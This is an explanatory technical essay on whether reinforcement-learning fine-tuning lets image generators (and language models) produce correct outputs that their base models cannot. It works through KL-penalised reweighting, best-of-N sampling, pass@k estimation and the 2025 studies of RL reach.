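# Can reinforcement learning make an image generator produce what its base model cannot?

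## Base models, reward training and best-of-N sampling

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its developers first train it on a huge, lightly sorted collection of images. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of this stage as getting as much knowledge of the world into the model as possible, with little concern for the quality of individual pictures or prompts. The result is the base model. It can draw a convincing street scene but may still put four cups on a table when the prompt specifies five, or place a dog on the wrong side of a bench.

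Developers have two ways to get more correct images. They can train the base model further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model draws images, a scoring program rates them, and each update makes the steps that led to high ratings more likely. The result is the RL-tuned model. They can also leave the base model unchanged, draw N images for the same prompt and keep the best one, which is called best-of-N sampling. Both methods work, but it is less clear whether RL gives anything that enough draws from the base model would not. For language models, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models do better than their base models when each gets one try, but worse when each gets many. Image generators build their output quite differently, so the result may or may not carry over.

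### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. A flow model starts from an image of pure random noise and removes the noise in small steps. At each step the network receives the current noisy image x, the prompt, and a time t that runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (clean picture). It returns a velocity v, a direction of change for every number in the image. Following v towards t = 0 leads towards the average of all the clean images that fit what the noisy one shows so far. The sampler moves a little way along it and asks the network again:

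x_next = x + (t_next − t) · v(x; t, prompt)

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tests Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a public model widely used in this research, with 40 such steps. In the first few, almost any picture that suits the prompt is still compatible with the noise, so the average of those pictures is a blur and only coarse structure settles. Finer detail comes later, once the broad layout has ruled out most alternatives.

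A seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. With the sampler above, the starting noise determines the image. *Value Flows* (2025) describes a flow as a smooth, invertible map that carries one draw of noise to one sample. The same model, prompt, settings and seed therefore always give the same image, and changing the seed changes the image. So each prompt corresponds to a distribution of images, and the model has some probability p of drawing a correct one. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the same starting noise can lead to different images. In principle, this leaves the overall distribution unchanged. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the deterministic sampler removes the randomness along the way and keeps the same distribution at each noise level. However, reward training needs a sampler that adds noise, for a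 reason explained below.

One more setting matters, because it changes what "the base model" means. Most generators run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerate the difference. Fan, Watkins and colleagues, in *DPOK* (2023), write the mix as

w · (prediction with prompt) + (1 − w) · (prediction without prompt)

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the second term vanishes. At w = 4.5 the sampler pushes well past the plain prediction, away from what the network would have drawn with no prompt at all. The effect is large. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, list SD3.5-M at 0.63 with w = 4.5 and at 0.23 with w = 1 on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. Techniques of this sort buy quality at the cost of diversity, as McAllister and colleagues point out,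 and diversity is what best-of-N lives on. The scale that gives the best single image need not give the best set of sixteen. Bhatnagar therefore tried four scales on separate prompts and chose the one with the best best-of-16 accuracy, which was 7, though the usual 4.5 turned out to give almost the same results.

### Training on a reward

RL comes from problems in which an agent takes a series of actions and collects a reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and independent work by Fan and colleagues the same year framed image generation this way by treating each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is the score that a function r gives the finished image.

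The move solves a real obstacle. To make good images more probable one needs to know how probable they are, and nobody can compute that exactly for a finished diffusion image, because an enormous number of paths could have led to it. A single noisy step is much simpler. It is a draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution whose centre the network sets, so its probability has an exact formula. Black and colleagues, who call their method DDPO, estimate the direction in which to change the network's weights as the average, over many generated paths, of

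r(final image, prompt) · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, prompt)

Each term of the sum is the change in weights that would make one step more likely. The reward multiplies every term, so all the steps on a path share credit for the final image. After the update, the model generates new images and the cycle repeats. The method uses only the number the scoring function returns, so that function can be a detector, a model of human taste, a measure of file size or anything else that outputs a number.

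Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise, and every image the model draws for some prompt is wrong. The formula then gives zero for that prompt, and the model learns nothing from it. Any improvement on that prompt has to come from partial credit in the reward, or from training on other prompts, which updates the same network weights. This is one reason to expect RL to amplify what a base model already does occasionally.

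There is also reason to expect more from RL, because the images for each round come from the model as updated in the previous round. Fan and colleagues contrast this with supervised training on a fixed set of good images from the base model, which can only include images the base model drew. With RL, small shifts can add up over many rounds. McAllister and colleagues describe the goal geometrically, as bending the velocities so that a larger share of the starting noises ends up at high-reward images. The noise stays the same, but some seeds that used to lead to wrong images now lead to right ones. This description leaves open whether those right images resemble what other seeds already gave or are ones the base model hardly ever drew.

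A model trained only to maximize the reward may fit quirks of the scorer and lose skills it had. To limit how far the model moves from the base model, Fan and colleagues add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They cannot compute this divergence for finished images, so they penalize the sum of the divergences at each step, which they prove is never smaller. With a KL penalty, the optimal distribution has a known formula, which reweights the base model's distribution according to the reward.

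The usual sampler for flow models, however, is deterministic and has no Gaussian step to reinforce. Flow-GRPO, the 2025 method behind many of the public RL-tuned checkpoints, adds noise to the sampling steps during training. McAllister and colleagues object that this makes updates inefficient. They roughly estimate that nearly half of the individual changes may push against the reward, and only the average change increases it. Meanwhile, anything the reward does not measure can drift. An RL-tuned model may therefore differ from its base in ways nobody intended, and a study that compares the two on a single score may miss those differences.

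### Pickers and judges

Best-of-N needs none of this, only a picker, which is the model or person that chooses among the N images. The judge is the model or person that decides, during evaluation, whether an image is correct. A typical picker is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Bhatnagar's main picker answers one yes/no question about whether the figure shows what the prompt describes, and its probability of "yes" is the score.

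How much best-of-N can achieve depends first on p, the base model's chance of producing a correct image. If p is 0.2, a set of 16 images contains at least one correct image 97% of the time. If p is 0.002, the figure is 3%, and even a set of 1,024 images contains no correct image about one time in eight. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that selecting from a model's output works when the model produces high-reward samples fairly often but is very inefficient otherwise, and that RL has the advantage when the samples wanted are ones the original model seldom generates.

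The other limit is the picker, because a correct image among sixteen is no use if the picker selects a wrong one. A perfect picker, which has access to the judge's verdicts, selects a correct image whenever there is one, so no other picker can score higher. Real pickers can fall far short of that. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew 100 programs per problem from a version of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one program passed the tests. When they kept only the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, it passed for 44.5% of the problems.

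The two November 2026 preprints most relevant to images disagree about whether the evaluation score should also select images. Wang and Ying use it for both, arguing that anyone could run their scores in practice because they need no reference image. Bhatnagar keeps practical selectors separate from judges in the main comparisons and holds that the metric is not available for selection in real use. Wang and Ying are right that the score can be run. But when the same score selects and grades, its errors are counted as successes, and a larger pool of images gives more chances for such an error. Their set-up measures what a model's distribution contains according to that score, not how often a user would end up with a correct picture.

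### Counting with pass@k

The standard measure of what a model can do in several tries is pass@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of k samples is correct. As Chen and colleagues observe, this is the same thing as best-of-k with a perfect picker. One could estimate it by drawing k images per prompt and looking, but the answer would jump about from one run to the next. They instead draw a larger number n for each prompt, count the c correct ones, and compute

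pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over prompts. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k that contain no correct sample.

Suppose a model draws 10 images, 2 of them correct, and we want to estimate pass@3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three images, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain neither correct image, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Using the success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8³ gives 0.49 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so errors in the estimated p do not cancel.

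When the score is a graded number instead of a yes or no, Wang and Ying take every possible set of N images from those drawn and average the highest reward in each set. For three images with rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the pairs have maxima of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the expected best of two is 0.77. This method extends the pass@k formula and matches it exactly when all the rewards are 0 or 1.

If none of the n images is correct, both estimators give zero for every k up to n, however large the true p is. At the usual 95% confidence level, a prompt with no success in 128 images could still have a success rate as high as 2.3% per image, or about one in 43.

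### Three meanings of "beyond the base model"

In the strictest sense, RL goes beyond the base model if it produces an image outside the base model's support, the set of all outputs to which the model gives non-zero probability (density, for images). Gaussian noise has non-zero density everywhere, and the density stays non-zero after a Gaussian step or a smooth invertible map, so in theory the base model's support includes every possible image. When Fan and colleagues write that the distribution RL aims for "can have much different support" from the original one, they presumably mean the region where the density is large enough to matter. Sampling cannot show that an image lies outside the support, because a thousand failures would be unsurprising even if its probability were one in a billion.

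A model's reach is the set of prompts for which it yields at least one correct image within a stated number of samples. The definition needs that limit because, as Yue and colleagues concede, with an astronomically large number of samples even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, and random pixels would eventually form any picture. They settle on 128 or 1,024 tries as realistic. Reach can be measured directly by drawing the stated number of images per prompt from the base and trained models and comparing which prompts each solves. Bhatnagar notes that "unsolved" means only that no confirmed success turned up among the images drawn, and that more samples, a different guidance scale or a different judge can change whether a prompt counts as solved.

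Under the remaining meaning, the RL-tuned model must earn a higher reward than the best of N base images, with no cutoff between correct and incorrect. This can also be measured directly, in two ways that test different things. Comparing a single RL-tuned image with N base images is useful to a buyer comparing prices. Giving both models N draws, as Wang and Ying do, shows what happened to the upper tail, the rare highest-scoring images for a prompt. Training could improve the typical image while making exceptional ones rarer, and then the RL-tuned model would lead at N = 1 and trail at some larger N.

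For image generators, the comparison needs a set of prompts, a judge and a stated number of draws, N. Does the RL-tuned model produce correct or higher-scoring images that the best of N images from the base model doesn't match? If the base model does match a single RL-tuned image, how many draws does it need? Bhatnagar calls the smallest such number the exchange rate.

An operator pays for RL once, during training, and for best-of-N on every image served. On an A100, a common data-centre processor, Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds per image for both the base and RL-tuned models, and 28.7 seconds for best-of-16 with a picker, 16.4 times as long. At those speeds, the time saved by RL makes up for each 1,000 processor-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. A service that handles fewer prompts than that uses less compute with best-of-16, provided sixteen draws are enough. If the base model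 succeeds on a prompt only once in a thousand tries, getting one correct image takes a thousand draws on average, or roughly half an hour on the same machine.

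## What reweighting a base model can and cannot produce

For prompts on which the base model succeeds only once in a thousand tries, RL is the better choice only if it can raise a success rate that low. For an idealised version of RL with a KL penalty, we can calculate exactly how much the rate can rise. Real training differs from this ideal in several ways, some of which reduce the gain and some of which could increase it.

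### The optimum of KL-penalised training

Take a single prompt. Let p(x) be the density with which the base model draws image x, r(x) the reward for that image, and q(x) any distribution that training might arrive at. KL-penalised RL looks for the q that maximises

(average of r(x) over images from q) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The number β sets the price of moving away from the base model, and KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. Uehara and colleagues give the solution:

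p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one. To see why this is the best q, write the reward as β · log exp(r(x)/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the penalty. The whole objective then becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at q = p*.

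For any finite reward, exp(r(x)/β) is positive and finite. Multiplying by it cannot make a zero density positive or a positive density zero, so p* has the same support as p. Two other consequences of the formula are easier to observe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no image becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. Images with equal rewards also keep their relative frequencies. For example, if all correct images of a cat earn the same reward and the base model puts the cat on a sofa nine times as often as on a roof, the reweighted model does too.

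### One factor for every prompt

Now let the reward be 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one. Write p, without the (x), for the base model's chance of a correct image and p′ for the same chance after reweighting. The correct images together had weight p and now have p · exp(1/β), while the wrong ones keep their weight of 1 − p. Dividing both by Z does not change their ratio, so

p′/(1 − p′) = exp(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

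The left side is the odds of success after training. Every prompt has its odds multiplied by the same number, whatever its starting point.

A sixfold increase in the odds of success corresponds to β = 0.56 and is about the average rise that Bhatnagar measured, though the rise varied widely between prompts. A prompt with a success rate of 0.40 has odds of 2 to 3, which become 4 to 1, or a success rate of 0.80. A prompt with a success rate of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, which become 6 to 99, or a success rate of 0.057, so it still fails more than nine times in ten.

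If reweighting multiplies the odds of success by a factor F of at least 1, F base images with a perfect picker are also always enough to match one reweighted image. When the base model's odds are o, all of N base images fail with probability 1/(1 + o)^N, and one reweighted image fails with probability 1/(1 + F·o). By Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + o)^F is at least 1 + F·o, so F base images are no more likely to all fail than the one reweighted image is. With a factor of six, six base images are enough on every prompt, and four are enough when the base model's success rate is 0.40. If it takes fifty base images to match one image from an RL-tuned model on some group of prompts, a uniform factor of six cannot explain the improvement.

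Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook the RL-trained ones when both had many tries. By the same algebra, exact reweighting cannot produce that reversal if the reward agrees with the judge, because it raises the success rate on every prompt where the rate is neither 0 nor 1. The reweighted model therefore leads at any equal number of tries, though its lead shrinks as both models approach certain success. When a base model does overtake, either the reward and the judge disagree about some outputs, or training has made correct answers rarer on some prompts.

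### How far best-of-N moves the distribution

Best-of-N also reweights the base model. Assume no two images get the same score, and take an image that scores higher than a share u of what the base model draws. The other N − 1 images all score lower with probability u^(N−1), and the image could be any of the N draws, so best-of-N multiplies its density by N · u^(N−1). With N = 16, images at the very top become 16 times as likely, and a median image becomes about 1/2,000 as likely.

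The KL divergence from the base model is the average of log(N · u^(N−1)) over the winners. Among winners, log u averages −1/N, which gives

log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 16 this is 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. It grows slowly with N; drawing 1,024 images instead of 16 takes 64 times as much compute but raises the figure to only 5.93 nats.

Researchers had long used this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one right and one wrong. Once best-of-N nearly always returns the right one, further draws change little, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing. For a right-or-wrong score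 and a success rate of 0.40, best-of-16 moves the distribution by about 0.91 nats, half of what the expression gives. Their proof covers models with a finite number of possible outputs. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to continuous outputs, which include images, and found conditions under which it is exact.

This distance limits how much the average reward can rise. If the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Mroueh shows that a model at divergence D from the base can raise the average reward by at most σ · √(2D). No training algorithm can exceed this limit, because at a given divergence it depends only on the spread of the base model's rewards. At 1.84 nats, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. When the rewards follow a bell curve, exact reweighting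 reaches this limit and best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, so the two methods perform similarly at an equal distance from the base model.

RL can move further from the base model than 1.84 nats. A model trained to a distance of 8 nats could gain up to four standard deviations, and best-of-N does not reach that distance until N is around 8,000. On this view, RL can beat any practical amount of sampling just by shifting more probability toward high-reward images that the base model can already produce.

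### What rarity costs

For the earlier prompt with a success rate of 0.002 per image, 1,024 tries include a correct image 87% of the time, but 128 tries do so only 23% of the time. Raising the rate sixfold, to 0.012, increases the figure for 128 tries to 78%. A rate of 0.012 is still poor for a user who wants one picture.

So in a test that gives each model 128 tries on this prompt, there is about a 60% chance that only the RL-tuned model solves it. Someone counting solved prompts would record a gain in reach, and a user with 128 tries would benefit from it. But the gain would come from a sixfold change in the odds of images the base model already produces, so a larger reach at a fixed number of tries does not rule out reweighting.

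The size of the change is more informative. To raise a success rate from 0.002 to 0.90, training must multiply the odds of success by about 4,500. The same factor would raise a success rate of 0.40 to 0.9997. If a model reaches 0.90 on prompts that began at 0.002 but only 0.80 on prompts that began at 0.40, no single factor can account for both changes.

### Why support decides almost nothing for images

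Since p* has the same support as p, KL-penalised RL never goes beyond the base model in the strictest sense. For images this rules out almost nothing, because the noise has positive density everywhere and the base model's support therefore already includes every possible image. The same is true after nearly any training, with or without a KL penalty.

An outcome can have positive density and still be too unlikely to occur in practice. For example, the probability that 10,000 noise values are all above zero is one in 2^10,000, so nobody will ever see such a draw even though it lies within the support of the noise.

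The usual design of image generators makes the test even less informative. Most of them denoise a latent, a grid of numbers smaller than the pixel grid, and a separate network called the decoder turns the finished latent into a picture. RL normally trains the denoising network and leaves the decoder unchanged, so the base model and the RL-trained model have the same support, which is every picture the decoder can produce.

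*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless relies on support. It treats the base model's support as the set of valid designs, such as natural images or natural proteins, and proves that its method never leaves that set, which it presents as protection against invalid outputs. But with Gaussian noise, the literal support contains television static along with every natural image. The method therefore protects against invalid outputs only if "support" means the region where the base model puts an appreciable amount of probability, and the boundary of that region is a matter of choice. The question is then how rare an image was under the base model and how common it is after training, which a yes-or-no test of support cannot answer.

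### When a trained diffusion model equals the formula

The formula applies to finished images, but the usual penalty adds up the divergences between the fine-tuned and base models at each denoising step. This sum can exceed the divergence between their finished images because the two models can differ in how they arrive at the same image. Uehara and colleagues prove that the excess vanishes at the exact optimum of the stepwise problem. At that optimum, the noisy images leading to a given finished image have the same distribution as under the base model, and the finished images follow p*.

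Their theorem treats the draw of the starting noise as the first step, so it holds only if training can make some starting noises more common than others. Ordinary training cannot do this, because the sampler draws its noise from the same bell curve before and after training.

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adjoint Matching* that when the noise distribution is fixed, the optimum reweights the images that can follow from each starting noise separately. Probability cannot move from a starting noise that leads mostly to bad images to a better one. Suppose half of all starting noises lead to a correct image 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so that the base model is right 40% of the time overall. With a factor of six, the formula raises this to 80%, but with the noise fixed, 70% becomes 93% and 10% becomes 40%, for an average of 67%. For a right-or-wrong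 reward, this departure from the formula can only reduce the gain.

It is most severe with the deterministic sampler that flow models normally use. Each starting noise then leads to exactly one image, so there is nothing to reweight. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that training with this penalty then has no effect.

Their remedy is to add so much noise during training that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. They call such a schedule memoryless. For a flow model that blends image and noise in a straight line, with t running from 1 (noise) to 0 (picture), the variance of the added noise per unit of time is

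σ(t)² = 2t/(1 − t)

This noise schedule is unbounded at the start, where it scrambles the initial draw, and falls to zero at the end, where noise would spoil the picture. They prove that, within the family of samplers they study, training must use this schedule if the model is to produce p* whatever amount of noise is used in sampling afterwards, including none. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) treats the schedule as sufficient for reaching p* and derives a training loss for other schedules.

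Even with the right schedule, an exact match requires a network that can represent p* for every prompt at once, and training that continues until it brings no further improvement. Public RL-tuned models seldom meet these conditions. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observe that most methods for tuning diffusion models on a reward optimize the reward alone and largely ignore the base distribution. A trained model can therefore differ less from its base model than the formula specifies, or much more.

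### Repeated rounds

How far small shifts can add up over many rounds of RL depends on which model the KL penalty refers to. Uehara and colleagues analyse a scheme with two penalties, one of weight β for leaving the original base model and one of weight γ for leaving the model of the previous round. For a fixed reward, the best distribution in round i is proportional to

exp(r(x)/(β + γ)) · p_(i−1)(x)^(γ/(β+γ)) · p(x)^(β/(β+γ))

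where p_(i−1) is the previous round's model.

With β = 0, the penalty refers only to the previous round's model, and the factors multiply without limit. At a factor of six per round, three rounds multiply the odds of success by 216 and five rounds by 7,776, which is enough to raise a success rate of 0.002 to 0.94. With β above zero, there is also a penalty for moving away from the original model. The factors still build up at first, but the combined factor approaches exp(1/β) and never exceeds it, so further rounds only bring training closer to the result of the single reweighting.

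Compounding five rounds of reweighting at a factor of six produces the same distribution as one reweighting at a factor of 7,776, with the same relative frequencies among correct images. In theory, a single round with a smaller β could therefore replace all five. Multiple rounds matter in practice because the model has to learn from samples. In a batch of 24 images, a prompt with a success rate of 0.002 has a 5% chance of yielding at least one correct image. That chance rises to 25% after one sixfold increase in the odds of success, and to 81% after a second. Early correct images therefore make later learning much faster, an effect that filtering the base model's output once cannot reproduce.

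Uehara and colleagues tested their scheme on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older public image model, and scored images with a program that predicts how people would rate their beauty from 1 to 10. They allowed each method the same number of scored images, which their scheme spread over four rounds. The better of their two variants reached 8.17, against 7.22 for a method that collected all its scores from the base model first and then trained once. A version that also trained in rounds, but without the penalty for leaving the previous model or the bonus for images whose score was uncertain, reached only 6.24, so rounds alone did not bring the improvement. The comparison shows the value of fresh samples for training, but it did not include best-of-N, so it leaves open whether the final images were better than the base model's best.

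### Uneven factors and missing penalties

The constant factor also depends on using the plain reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that Flow-GRPO adapts to images, draws a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived what this does for a right-or-wrong reward. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the odds factor relative to the base model becomes

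exp(1/(β · √(p(1 − p))))

where p is the success rate in the previous round. The square root is small when successes are rare, so rare successes receive a much stronger push. If β is such that a prompt at 0.40 gets a factor of six in the first round, a prompt at 0.01 gets a factor of nearly 7,000. Later rounds recompute the factor from the new success rate and apply it to the original base model, so such a jump need not last. Mroueh proves that under mild assumptions the success rate settles at a value above the base model's.

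If an RL-tuned model improves far more on some prompts than on others, reweighting could still explain the gains, though a single constant factor could not. Under this analysis, each prompt has its own factor, and the correct images for that prompt keep their old proportions relative to one another. To show that training did something other than reweight, one would have to check which correct images appear, as well as how often.

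The formula also holds when the KL penalty is weak. As β shrinks towards zero, p* approaches the base model with its wrong images removed, so the success rate approaches 100% on every prompt where the base model has any chance of success. When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer ties the model to the base model, and every distribution that contains only top-scoring images is equally good. That includes a distribution that repeats a single image and one made up of images the base model would almost never produce. The details of the training determine which distribution a model reaches.

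To generate high-reward samples that may be missing from the original training data, Uehara and colleagues therefore recommend methods that can run without the penalty. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because base models constantly draw pictures that are not in their training data. An image can be new relative to the data and still be ordinary for the base model.

### Prompts on which every sample fails

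All of these effects require the base model to succeed at least occasionally. Mroueh assumes that its success rate is above zero, but in practice training also has to sample a success. In GRPO, as in DDPO, the reward provides no training signal for a prompt when every image sampled for it fails. With a success rate of 0.002 and groups of 24, this happens 95% of the time. The enormous amplification factor for rare successes is therefore partly a product of the theory, which treats the success rate as known, whereas training has to discover it by sampling.

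If training draws only a few dozen images per prompt in each round, it will miss many prompts that a user could solve by drawing a thousand images. Partial credit can help, for instance by scoring an image with four of the five requested cups above one with two.

Learning from other prompts can help too. The formula optimizes each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. A model that sometimes puts a dog to the left of a bench can learn from those successes, and may then place a teapot to the left of a lamp, even if it failed every time it tried the teapot prompt in training.

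There is good evidence that learning carries over in this way. Bhatnagar tested an RL-tuned SD3.5-M on 140 prompts that did not appear in training. They featured everyday objects that the detector behind the training reward cannot recognise, so the reward could not have scored them. The share of images that two automatic judges both rated correct rose from 67.1% to 92.8%. Reweighting the images for each training prompt separately would not have changed the images for these prompts, so the gain must have come through the shared weights.

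The prompts used the same sentence templates as the training set, and the base model already got two thirds of the images right. The result therefore establishes transfer to unfamiliar objects, but not to prompts on which the base model almost always fails. Transfer can also be harmful. An update that improves results on one prompt can make correct images rarer on another, and with enough draws on that second prompt, the base model would produce more correct images than the updated model.

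## The 2025 result on language models and the replies to it

Yue and colleagues found this kind of loss in language models trained with RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task, it runs the code against tests. The reward and the judge therefore agree almost perfectly, a level of agreement that no image experiment can match.

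### The experiments

The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Yue and colleagues compared each with a public version trained with RL on school and competition problems, and added two RL-trained models known for high competition scores. They also tested two RL-trained programming models and a vision-language model they had trained on geometry problems with figures. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. For most tests, an answer could run to 16,384 tokens (word fragments). The temperature, which controls how random each choice of token is, was 0.6 for both models.

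Given tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook the RL-trained ones on every mathematics benchmark. The programming and figure problems showed the same pattern. On Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9%, or roughly 24 problems, at 128 tries. Among the competition models, RL training gave a lead of nearly 30% at first, but this also became a deficit as the number of tries grew.

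The success rates on individual problems explain the reversal. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minerva, RL raised many problems from low success rates to rates near 1, but it also increased the number of problems with no correct answer. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model also solved almost every problem that the RL-trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues then ran their own training with six RL algorithms. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On held-out problems, the base model's pass@256 exceeded the RL-trained model's pass@1 by more than 40 percentage points for all six algorithms.

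Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its base. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Reduced randomness can therefore explain only part of the drop in pass@k.

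### How two success rates make the curves cross

Two problems are enough to produce a crossing. Suppose the base model solves one with probability 0.10 per try and the other with probability 0.02, and RL changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.

| Tries (k) | Base, first problem | Base, second problem | Base, average | RL-trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
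| 4 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The RL-trained model is more than seven times as accurate on a single try, but it can never solve more than half of the set. The base model overtakes it at the fourteenth try. By then RL's large improvement on the first problem makes little difference, because the base model usually solves that problem within fourteen tries.

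Even if the second rate were 0.001 rather than zero, the RL-trained model would average 0.56 after 128 tries, still far behind the base model. A reversal at large k therefore does not show that the RL-trained model can no longer produce correct answers to some problems.

### Enough samples and lucky guesses

Random chance cannot explain how the base model catches up within 1,024 tries. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would match a given ten-token answer only about once in 10^50 attempts. This answers the common objection that the base model's catching up means little because any model produces anything if one draws enough samples.

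Guessing the final answer is a more serious problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes came from luck by reading the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they looked at problems that a model had solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its samples. The base model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer rested on valid reasoning. The RL-trained model also had 25, and 23 had at least one validly reasoned answer. On AIME 2024 the counts were five out of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four out of six for the RL-trained model. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that the base model depended more on luck. The programming results support the same conclusion, since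 code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

To find out whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's answers, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity. For an answer of T tokens, this is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log P(token t | problem, earlier tokens))

with the probabilities taken from the base model. Low perplexity means that the base model finds the text easy to predict. They drew 16 answers from each model for each of two AIME problems. The RL-trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model found them as predictable as its more typical work.

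The test can miss important changes because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens depends on one step that the base model would take once in a thousand times. That step raises the perplexity by less than 1%, so RL could have made such steps common without visibly changing the measure. The test can't be applied as simply to image generators, because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute.

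### Longer training

The main opposing claim came from researchers at the chip company Nvidia and elsewhere, who published a training recipe called ProRL in 2025. They argued that the reversal appears in fields the base model already knows well, and that longer training on other tasks lets a model solve new problems. The recipe includes a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. In the idealised theory, such resets remove the limit on how far repeated reweighting can go.

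Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL and several other models. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. In the version of October 2026, they gave each trained model and its base model the same number of tries and recorded which questions each one solved. The main ProRL comparison allowed 8,192 tries per question in mathematics and 2,048 in other subjects. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model missed, and missed 175 that its base model solved. Both models solved another 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793.

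Losses outnumbered gains in all eight model pairs, but not always by much. Out of roughly 3,000 questions, two models with 14 billion parameters gained 8 and 16 and lost 23 each, for net losses of 15 and 7.

These totals leave out a collection of logic puzzles on which ProRL had trained, where results vary from puzzle to puzzle. In one type, the task is to colour a graph with 20 nodes so that no two connected nodes share a colour. The first ProRL model solved 88% of these on the first try, and the base model solved none. The base model reached 41% after 1,024 tries and 90% after 4,096. A study that stopped at 1,024 tries would have reported a large gain in reach, most of which disappeared by 4,096 tries.

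Given many tries, the RL-trained model ProRL solved more problems than its base model on one kind of task but fewer on another. On a planning puzzle called boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 tries, by 49% to 35%. When the task was to count animals' legs, it led by 28% to 4% on the first try but trailed by 30% to 40% after 1,024.

Part of ProRL's advantage on the puzzles could have come from formatting. The base model often wrote a usable answer in a form the checking program rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, while ProRL had learned the expected form in training. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and converted answers to the required format before comparing the models. Otherwise, some solutions the base model could already produce would have been counted as new ones from RL.

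Lucky guesses could distort the comparison in the other direction. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 tries and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Random guesses among the possible whole-number answers would solve nearly all of the problems in that many tries. The base model's final answers were also more varied, which gave it more chances to guess correctly. Wu and colleagues warn that even infrequent false acceptances can affect the results when a model gets many tries. The losses on AIME are therefore weaker evidence than those on programming tasks.

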